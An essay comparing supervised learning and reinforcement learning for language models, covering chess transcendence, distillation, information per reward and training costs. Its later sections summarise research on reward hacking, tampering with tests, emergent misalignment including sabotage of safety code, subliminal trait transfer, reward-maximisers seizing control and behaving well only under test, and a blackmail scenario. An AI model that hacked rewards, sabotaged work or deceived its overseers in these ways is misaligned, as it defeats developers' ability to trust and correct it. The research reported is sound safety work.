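A model trained only on human games can sometimes outplay the people who played them, even with no stronger program to label the positions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the moves of chess games from Lichess, capping the players' rating in each training set. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The paper calls this transcendence, meaning that a model outperforms every expert who supplied its data.

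Their models surpassed the players only at a low temperature, the setting at which a model almost always picks the move it considers most likely. Suppose the training data mixes $k$ players equally, and player $i$ chooses move $y$ in position $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. The policy with the lowest loss is their average,

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

A model that samples its moves from this average gets the average of the players' rewards, so it can't do better than the best of them. If it always picks the most likely move instead, it in effect takes a vote among the players.

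For example, suppose there are three players and three equally common kinds of position, and each position has ten legal moves. Each player always finds the best move in a different kind of position and moves at random in the other two. In any position, one player gives the best move a probability of 100% and the other two give it 10%, so its average is 40%. Every other move averages less than 7%. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time, as does a model that samples from the average. But a model that always picks the move with the highest average finds the best one every time.

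This works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of programmers write the careless program for the meeting-room exercise, it wins the vote every time.

Shared mistakes may also explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In their data, for positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the training sets that included stronger players. This fits their explanation, but it is hard to generalise from three training sets.

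Most of the gain came from avoiding blunders. In the weakest-trained model's games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with large gains in a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging effect "skill denoising" and add two others. In "skill selection", a model relies on whichever expert is good at the given question. In "skill generalization", it combines what different experts know to do something none of them could do alone. They studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of an artificial collection of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped. Skill generalization matters most for superhuman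 AI because it could produce answers that were not in anyone's work. However, a test with artificial facts can't show how much a model could achieve this way in real research.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In language models, some of the best evidence for supervised learning over RL comes from DeepSeek's smaller models. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, in two ways. One version went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science. The other had only SFT on the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

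| Test | Direct RL | SFT on R1's outputs | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

SFT did better than direct RL on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models needs enormous computing power and might still not match distillation. In earlier attempts, RL had not meaningfully improved a 7-billion-parameter or a 16-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

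Results since then have been mixed. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that the literature disagrees about which method works better. In their own tests, RL usually beat distillation, and distillation followed by RL did best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends distilling first, then adding RL if further gains are worth the cost. DeepSeek had left RL out of its distilled models to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding it would improve them substantially.

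DeepSeek's experiment shows that supervised learning can replace RL for the student, but it doesn't show this for the teacher, which learned through RL. Training R1-Zero alone took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts at problems. The student could skip this trial and error because DeepSeek had already done it to train the teacher.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar division of labour, in which a compute-intensive policy explores and checks its work and a distilled one runs quickly. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes RL itself as a way of generating data. This description fits R1 well, but it gives no reason to think a developer could have got the dataset without RL, because RL is the process that generates it.

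Replacing RL for the teacher as well would require an equally good dataset built without any RL-trained model. One option is to filter the base model's own answers, but doing this in repeated rounds is RL by Byrnes's definition. Another is to use human-written solutions, but DeepSeek found that models distilled from strong teachers consistently outperformed models trained directly on human-written data. It also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

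### Better labels without reinforcement learning

Search is the best-tested alternative, but it is much harder to use on text than in chess. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 ways to play the next two. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ways to write the next two.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried training on answers found by tree search. It split answers into steps and used a model that estimated their value to guide the search. To keep the search manageable, it limited how many continuations each step could have, but this meant the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. It also had trouble training a model to judge unfinished reasoning accurately. Search helped the model answer questions, but DeepSeek couldn't get the model to keep improving by training on the results. It cautioned that this failure doesn't prove the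 approach can't work.

A program can check every step of a formal proof, so a label can be correct even if no person has read it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a proof checker to provide the reward for RL. DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaGeometry, didn't use RL. A rule-based program generated about 100 million examples by drawing random figures, deducing facts about them and recording the proofs, and a language model learned from these examples by supervised learning. Working with the rule-based program, the model solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, close to the average for gold medallists. This is strong evidence that superhuman labels don't always require RL, but few subjects have rules that let a program generate so many useful proofs.

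Aggregation works for both chess and language models. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. A developer could fine-tune a model on such answers without a verifier. But taking the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting helps little when the right answer is rarely the most common one, so aggregation improves fairly good models much more than weak ones.

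A label can also be better than human work because someone recorded it in hindsight. A record of past weather contains the correct forecast for each day, including days that every forecaster got wrong. The relabelling by Ghugare and colleagues also used hindsight, but only in simulated control tasks. A developer can also construct a problem backwards from its solution. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment and gives a factoring problem that nobody else may be able to solve. But the factors don't show how to find them, so a model may learn nothing useful from a million such examples. AlphaGeometry's data avoided this difficulty by including the steps of each proof.

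Finally, people can produce better labels by working longer. If a team spends a month on each solution and a model learns to produce similar ones in an hour, the model surpasses anyone who has only an hour. It could also combine the skills of many specialists. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill already takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and set out how to grade answers. This approach can match the best that people can do with plenty of time, but to go further, the model would have to generalise beyond its examples. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would also keep a model from finding better ways of reasoning that people don't use, so it trained R1-Zero without any.

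## What a label and a reward teach, and what they cost

A team that spends a month on each solution may produce excellent labels, but few developers could pay for many of them. RL replaces the expert's solution with the model's own attempts and a test to score them, and these also cost money. For tasks that people can do, the choice between labels and rewards depends largely on how much a model learns from each and how much each costs.

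### Bits per label and bits per reward

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much information a label and a reward provide, measured in bits. The result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. More generally, an outcome with probability $q$ provides $-\log_2 q$ bits, so unlikely outcomes provide more.

Suppose the right answer to a question is one token long and the model gives it with probability $p$. In supervised learning, the label reveals the right answer, which is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits. In RL, the model guesses and finds out only whether it was right. A pass has probability $p$ and is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits, the same as the label. A failure has probability $1-p$ and is worth $-\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The average over passes and failures is the entropy of $p$,

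$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

and it is the most that an attempt can teach on average.

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from a label | Bits from a pass/fail reward, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

When the model's chance of guessing correctly is 0.001, the label provides almost 900 times as much information as the reward, because nearly every guess fails, as expected. As the model improves, the label becomes less surprising, and at 0.5 the two provide the same amount. Above 0.5, the reward seems to provide more.

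The reward's advantage over the label at pass rates above 0.5 is partly an illusion. Anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a given guess would pass, so on a question like this the reward can't add anything to the label. The extra 0.32 bits in the last row come from uncertainty about which answer the model will pick. It still makes sense to use labels early and rewards late, because labels give far more information early on, and by the end their advantage is so small that the developer can choose whichever is cheaper.

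Patel adds that little of a model's training takes place at high success rates. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute, imply that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of compute. An untrained model that chooses among 100,000 tokens starts with a success rate of 1 in 100,000, so it needs five tenfold rises to reach 100%. Going from 50% to 100% takes only about 6% of the total compute.

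Rare successes also make RL noisy. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 88% of groups of 128 attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Most of the other groups contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of about +11 under Microsoft AI's formula, compared with +1.73 for each passing program in the meeting-room example. The model therefore gets occasional large updates toward whatever that one attempt did.

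Developers try to avoid this by choosing problems of middling difficulty. Microsoft AI uses only problems that the model solves 5% to 80% of the time, which keeps the entropy of each attempt's result above 0.28 bits. Self-play has a similar effect, because a player facing an equal opponent wins about half the time. Developers can also give the model more than one score per attempt, for example by crediting good early steps, though DeepSeek had trouble doing this reliably. On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token but needs a teacher model.

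### Which bits matter

The comparison treats all bits as equally useful. Suppose a programmer's solution to the meeting-room exercise is 200 tokens long and the model's loss on it averages 0.8 nats per token, so the solution carries about 230 bits. If the model gives the correct comparison symbol a probability of 30%, that symbol accounts for only 1.7 of those bits. Many of the other bits concern variable names, comments and layout. A test result gives at most 0.8 bits when a quarter of the model's own programs pass, but that information is about whether the program works.

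Patel also points out that written instructions for a task usually leave out the reasoning a model needs to correct its own mistakes. For both reasons, a bit from RL may be worth much more than a bit from pretraining.

But the model may have to write thousands of tokens to get one reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord compared the information gained per token in pretraining and RL. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict much of the next token, so he estimates the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. For RL, he used DeepSeek-R1's roughly 12,000 tokens per AIME problem as a guide, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. He guessed that agents use a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. At that length,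 RL offers roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

Ord stresses that these are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He also accepts that much internet text has little value.

He suggests that RL's shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects developers never had in mind, such as the politics of the Ming dynasty, while RL improves the skills they chose to train. The slower progress on WeirdML V2 fits this idea. If he is right, developers will have to pay for separate training for many of the skills they want.

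### How much more reinforcement learning would help

Ord made a second estimate in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME. A hundred times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training. In a web version, *How well does RL scale?*, he guesses that an improvement as large as one GPT generation would take a million times more RL training.

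Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure is based on little data, since the charts have few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. Better algorithms can also change how fast performance improves with compute. In a study at a much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. RL has also made some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of compute per answer, so more compute per answer can't always replace RL training.

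Developers also pay for training only once. A $1 billion training run spread over a billion sessions adds one dollar to the cost of each. In his essay on learning on the job, also for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives this argument as the optimists' response to the point that models learn inefficiently.

Developers have greatly increased their spending on RL. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described this spending as generally small, especially compared with spending on pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a later SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In this estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%.

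The later quarters are projections, and post-training includes supervised stages. Some of the compute also goes to models that grade the answers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. This is compatible with the estimate, but the filing doesn't show how much of that went to RL.

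Such a large shift suggests that developers value the few bits RL provides. But the amount of compute alone is weak evidence of their value, because a less efficient method needs more compute to achieve the same thing.

### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used small chess models to test how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. To compare different divisions of the budget, they started RL from models at many stages of pretraining.

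For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's best share of the compute rose from 5% on small budgets to 32% on large ones. Starting RL too early gained little, because the extra practice didn't make up for the weaker model. Shen and colleagues summarise their results with the formula

$$R = f(L) + g\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, $L$ the pretraining loss, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute used for RL and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, $g$, until the model gets close to its maximum score. A lower pretraining loss raises $f(L)$, and $g$ was larger for models that had trained on more games. Pretraining therefore improved both the score at a given level of RL and the return on further RL. A language model with one billion parameters showed the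 same pattern in mathematics.

These results support using labels early and rewards late. RL's best share of compute was still rising with the budget, so the results don't show that frontier developers should give it about a third. The human games were also free to download, and a developer who had to pay players to produce them would probably switch to RL sooner.

### The price of expert work

Pretraining labels are cheap because people have already written the text. For skills that the web covers poorly, developers pay experts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who draft securities filings and consultants who write market research. The companies that organise this work earn billions of dollars a year. According to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts,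 AI developers' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026. Compute still costs much more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Much of the money spent on training data goes to RL. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers including Meta and Google DeepMind, was working mostly on RL by February 2026. Experts may now write tasks, tests and grading rules instead of answers, though they often still have to write some answers to get RL started.

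According to SemiAnalysis, a single high-quality software task for RL now costs more than $10,000, but the developer can use it many times. If the model makes 1,000 attempts at a $10,000 task, the task costs $10 per attempt, plus the computing. The attempts also change as the model improves, whereas an expert's solution stays the same.

Long tasks slow both kinds of training. An engineer who demonstrates a week-long project produces one example a week, often with little record of the reasoning behind it. RL attempts are getting long too. In Microsoft AI figures that Lambert reproduces, the median attempt takes 2 minutes for following instructions, 34 minutes for competitive programming and 93 minutes for software engineering. A developer can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but if each one takes a month, the first reward still takes a month to arrive.

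For a task that nobody can demonstrate, the developer needs another source of labels, such as search, or a way to score attempts.

### Why attempts must be repeatable

In his essay on learning on the job, Patel argues that to make RL practical, developers need both a test and the ability to run many attempts from the same starting point. When a long attempt succeeds, the reward doesn't show which of its hundreds of actions mattered. The developer finds out by comparing it with attempts that started the same way but went differently. If the situation changes between attempts, a better score may come from that change rather than from the model's actions.

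Patel uses this to explain why AI has progressed more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) than at coding. Success is often easy to check in both. A program can confirm that a model ordered the right item from a shop as easily as it can run a test suite. But copies of a model can practise a coding task in identical sandboxes, whereas they can't keep practising Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

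Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, but this takes a lot of work. Better coding models could greatly reduce that work, and building the copies would also be good practice for them. Patel therefore expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build them. He also attributes the delay to base models having less good training data that combines text and images, and to video quickly filling a model's context window.

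Copies of software won't help as much with learning to win court cases or elections, because a simulated jury or electorate is useful only if it responds like a real one. People can learn from a few real cases or elections, but current models need far more examples, so the lack of repeatable attempts is a greater obstacle for them.

### Which kind of training costs least

If a task can be attempted repeatedly, and each attempt costs $c$ dollars and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ dollars on average. Once the tests exist, sampling is cheaper than paying an expert $D$ dollars for a demonstration when $p$ is greater than $c/D$. With attempts at $1 and demonstrations at $1,000, sampling is cheaper if more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RL both benefit from these cheap successes.

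Labels take the fewest resources for knowledge and skills that people have already written down in large quantities, which is why pretraining comes first. They also take fewer resources than rewards for a procedure that the model almost never gets right but an expert can show in a few minutes. Rewards take fewer resources for math and programming problems that the model sometimes solves, especially if one set of tests can score thousands of attempts.

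For most long tasks that people can do and software can simulate, combining demonstrations with practice should cost least. A few demonstrations can raise the success rate above the threshold, after which practice is cheaper than more demonstrations. Noonan and colleagues used this combination in their database experiment.

Neither method makes it easy to teach a model to found companies or win elections. Developers can pay experienced people to explain their decisions and can train models on records of past cases, but each record shows only what happened after the choice someone made. RL could explore other choices, but only through slow trials in the real world. The most practical approach may therefore be the one AI companies are already betting on, which is practice on tasks that are easier to repeat.

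## Would supervised training be safer?

Practice on repeatable tasks gives a model a huge number of chances to find any flaw in the scoring, and RL then makes attempts that exploit the flaw more common. Supervised training on examples that people wrote and checked seems to avoid this problem, so some safety researchers would accept a weaker or more expensive model if it were trained without RL. Their critics think most of the danger comes from the training data or the tasks and would remain without RL.

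### What a label leaves to exploit

In 2019 Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI safety, argued that supervised training is safer because a simple program compares the model's output with a stored label, and nothing else processes that output during training. In the meeting-room exercise, SFT raises the probability of a programmer's solution and never runs the model's own code, so the model gains nothing by writing a program that just prints 2. In RL, the sandbox runs the code the model writes, so that code can affect its own score.

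Dai thought this would also rule out self-confirming predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. If nobody reads the model's forecasts during training, the model can't learn to make forecasts that come true for this reason.

After discussing the argument with others, he replaced it with two weaker claims. One is that a supervised loss is usually simpler to compute than a reward and therefore harder to tamper with, though he wasn't sure that anyone should rely on this for safety. The other is that supervised learning doesn't explore, so the model can't discover a way to cheat by chance. It could still cheat if it came to care about the loss as a goal and could interfere with the computer that calculates it. RL can also produce cheating by reinforcing a cheat that the model tried by chance.

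In Dai's revised view, dropping RL removes one of two ways a model could come to cheat. There is plenty of evidence that models come to cheat this way in RL. The other way, in which a model trained only on labels tries to reduce its own loss, is so far mostly a theoretical concern.

### Room for unforeseen solutions

The forum writer porby argues that the danger depends on how much freedom training leaves over the way to succeed. In porby's example, a developer wants a simulated two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. The developer could reward the robot only for reaching the top, or reward every well-placed step. Rewarding each step makes training easier and leaves few ways to succeed except walking. If training somehow succeeded with a reward only for reaching the top, the robot might instead exploit an error in the simulated physics and launch itself across the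 map.

Supervised training on recordings of a person walking leaves even less freedom, because every movement has a target. But porby doesn't conclude that developers should avoid RL. A robot that moves at random will never reach a mountain 15 kilometres away, so it would learn nothing from a reward for getting there. RL works in practice because something else guides it, such as a pretrained model, the rules of a game or rewards for partial progress. This guidance also narrows the range of solutions that training can find.

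Byrnes replies that training can be guided enough to succeed and still leave an AI free enough to surprise its designers. Nobody could have predicted from the design of the human brain that people would invent nuclear weapons. An AI founding a company, his usual example of what future AI will do, would have the same kind of freedom.

According to porby, the label "RL" is little help in judging the danger, because it covers both rewarding each step and rewarding only the final result, and rewarding each step leaves a model less freedom in how it does the task. Byrnes thinks the label does matter, because he defines RL more narrowly, and RL in that sense makes a system's outputs harder to predict. Training only on demonstrations can't give a model the kind of freedom that worries him, because a demonstration shows how to do the task as well as what to achieve.

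### Predictors and goals

Another argument for supervised training is that training a system to maximise reward can give it dangerous goals. In 2024 Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that a sufficiently capable system trained to maximise reward over a long period would have a reason to take control of its reward and stop people from interfering. They also doubted that testing could show such a system to be safe, because it might recognise the test and behave well until it ended. A system trained to predict has no such reason built into its training, because a correct prediction scores equally well whatever outcome it predicts.

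In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Cohen's co-authors, set out a design based on this difference, called "Scientist AI". One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions by weighting those theories by probability, and gives the uncertainty of each answer. The system would have no plans of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

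He proposes using such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail is the more modest aim, since judging a plan is often easier than producing one. But it is useful only once somebody has built an agent, perhaps with RL, so it would make RL safer without replacing it.

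*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2023, proposes getting useful work directly from a predictor. A developer writes the beginning of a document, such as the title page of a paper by an excellent research team, and the model predicts the rest. The main danger they identify comes from accurate prediction, because a model has to estimate who wrote a document to continue it well. If the opening describes work beyond any person's ability, the most likely author is an AI, possibly a hostile one, and the model will write what that AI would have written. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking only for work that people could plausibly have done. This makes the method safer but gives up most of the superhuman abilities that people say require RL.

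Leaving out RL can also increase the risk. One participant in the forum debate with porby pointed out that without RL, a developer needs a "smarter" model to get the same amount of useful work, and that much of the danger depends on how smart the model is. Kaplan's figures suggest the difference could be large, since OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite having a weaker base model. A developer trying to match o3's score with only pretraining and light fine-tuning would presumably need a far stronger base model. Anyone who later obtained that model could use RL to make it much more capable than o3.

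### When a score selects the examples

These arguments for supervised training assume that the examples came from people or from some process that doesn't depend on a score. If a developer instead samples a model's outputs and keeps those that pass a check, fine-tuning on them is mathematically equivalent to RL under certain conditions, and the selection creates the same pressure toward cheating.

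The pressure depends on how often the model can do the task honestly. Suppose a test suite has a flaw, and in 0.1% of its attempts the model writes a program that exploits it. The table shows what a filter would keep from an easy exercise and from a hard one.

| Exercise | Honest solutions among all attempts | Cheats among all attempts | Cheats among the attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
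| Hard | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |

Fine-tuning on the attempts that pass would teach the model mostly honest programming on the easy exercise and mostly cheating on the hard one. The optimum of RL with a small KL penalty has almost exactly the same proportions, so the choice of method makes no difference here. Either a solution written by a programmer or a better test suite would avoid the problem.

RL can examine more attempts than one round of filtering, and it samples new attempts after each update. If the model writes a particular cheat once in a million attempts, a dataset of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing it. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero used about 5.3 million attempts, which would contain about five instances of the cheat. Once RL has reinforced one of them, later attempts are more likely to include the cheat. Many rounds of rejection sampling have the same effect,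 even though every update is supervised.

A commenter in another forum debate therefore attributes the danger to online learning, in which a model keeps learning from its own new attempts, rather than to RL itself. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a program trained online learned to drive a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The commenter adds that RL on a fixed dataset is surprisingly robust even when the rewards are wrong, because a cautious learner avoids actions that are missing from its data.

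Critics of this reply object that the same caution limits ability, because a learner that avoids anything new won't make the discoveries people want from advanced AI. Another participant distrusted part of the evidence, a result in the cited study where a Decision Transformer kept behaving well when given wrong rewards. He thought it about 80% likely that a better-designed one would have responded to them. If a method is safe from wrong rewards only because it ignores rewards, it doesn't learn from correct ones either.

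Fixed data have one practical advantage that doesn't depend on the mathematics, which is that they can be labelled carefully. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (Dearnaley, 2025) recommends training on labelled examples, and in the discussion that followed, Dearnaley compared labelling a dataset with rating outputs during online RL. The online rater has to work quickly and without human help, while the model keeps shifting toward outputs that the rater wrongly scores highly. Someone labelling a dataset can take months and ask colleagues for help, and the examples don't change in response to the labels.

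He also expects less trouble from a model that learns two categories, good and bad, and produces outputs from the good one. RL pushes a model toward the highest score, which may come from an output unlike anything the rater has seen. Asking only for "good enough" keeps the model nearer to examples that someone has checked. But this protection is weak if most of the examples labelled "good" are cheats, as the table shows.

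### Misbehaviour learned from rewards and from examples

Experiments have tested whether bad behaviour needs a reward. The clearest evidence about RL comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), which taught a pretrained model about reward hacking through synthetic documents, then trained it by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that were known to be open to hacking.

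The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests unrelated to coding scores, for example by expressing harmful goals and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. This is misalignment in the sense that the model acted against its developers' aims.

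When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, it still hacked the tasks but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The actions and rewards were much the same in both cases, so the wider misbehaviour depended on whether hacking counted as acceptable in context. The synthetic documents had made the hacks easier to find, so the experiment shows what can follow from hacking but not how often ordinary training would lead to hacking.

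A similar spread can occur without rewards. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning that it was insecure. On a set of non-coding questions chosen to show the effect, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

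In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the misalignment did not appear. This matches Anthropic's finding about permission to hack. In both experiments, the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would do such a thing, and it learned this as effectively from supervised learning as from RL.

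A careful reader could have rejected Betley's dataset because the fault was visible in each example. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues tested what happens when every final answer is honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with one incorrect test, so only a program tailored to the incorrect test could pass them all. They first used a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation) that encouraged the model to pass at any cost, and it cheated in 28% of its attempts.

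They then removed the solutions that cheated. For each problem, they sampled ten solutions to find an honest one, and they used another model to filter out any remaining cheating. The final dataset had only 146 examples, so they could read many of them, and they removed two or three cheating solutions that the filter had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions, without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

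After training with the prompt removed, the model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. After training with the prompt left in, it cheated less than before, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. The difference seems to come from the reasoning before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. Without the prompt, nothing in the example explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them unprompted.

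The effect depended on how often a model already cheated. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, because these two already cheated often and the honest endings helped. In every case, leaving the prompt out led to more cheating than leaving it in. Azarbal and colleagues are almost certain that this isn't why frontier models hack today. They also did not test training on the answers alone, which would show directly whether the reasoning causes the effect. Even so, the experiment suggests that filtering on outcomes may not make rejection sampling safe, since the filter was close to perfect.

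Larger datasets will rarely be that clean. *Countdown-Code* studies a math puzzle that a model can pass either by solving it or by tampering with the check. Models learned to tamper from supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions when as little as 1% of the data contained tampering. In a dataset the size of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, 1% would be 8,000 examples, and a few people could not find them by reading through the data.

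In *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the filtered lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a misaligned model likewise made the second model give misaligned answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

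The transfer generally worked only when teacher and student started from the same base model. When they do, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, also moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single step. The result matters most for developers who train a model on its own earlier outputs or those of a closely related model, as in rejection sampling and much distillation, and text written by people doesn't carry this risk.

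### Teaching values in pretraining

If examples can teach bad character so easily, they should be able to teach good character too, and some researchers want to start teaching it before fine-tuning. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* says that when systems like AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against themselves, it wasn't clear how anyone would teach them human values. Pretraining on human text made this look more feasible. Dearnaley argues that a model trained on most of the internet already has a detailed picture of what people value, so the remaining problem is getting the model to act on those values.

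Tomasz Korbak, who had earlier criticised the use of RL for fine-tuning, led the first major study of this approach, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). The researchers automatically scored pieces of the pretraining text for problems such as offensive language, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece. After training, they prompted the model with the good marker. This is return conditioning applied to pretraining, and it reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten with little loss of ability. It worked better than deleting the bad text, because the model could still learn from that text and also learned that it was bad.

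In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several such methods in *Safety Pretraining*. They filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it with explanations of the harm, added examples of refusals and marked harmful passages. On standard tests, attempts to get the model to produce harmful content succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%.

Those two studies were mostly about harmful text, while Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects how an AI behaves. Pretraining data contain many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may predict that it will do the same. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible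 actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for reaching many goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The second column of figures covers scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
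| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents described an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it would be wrong and chooses something else. The filtered model had seen little about such decisions. The additions lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could use the method on an existing base model.

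The models chose between two written options and did not take any action, so the figures are limited evidence about real behaviour. The models were also too small for realistic work with tools.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested related methods on Anthropic's models. They trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. Although the documents weren't about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a fictional scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone.

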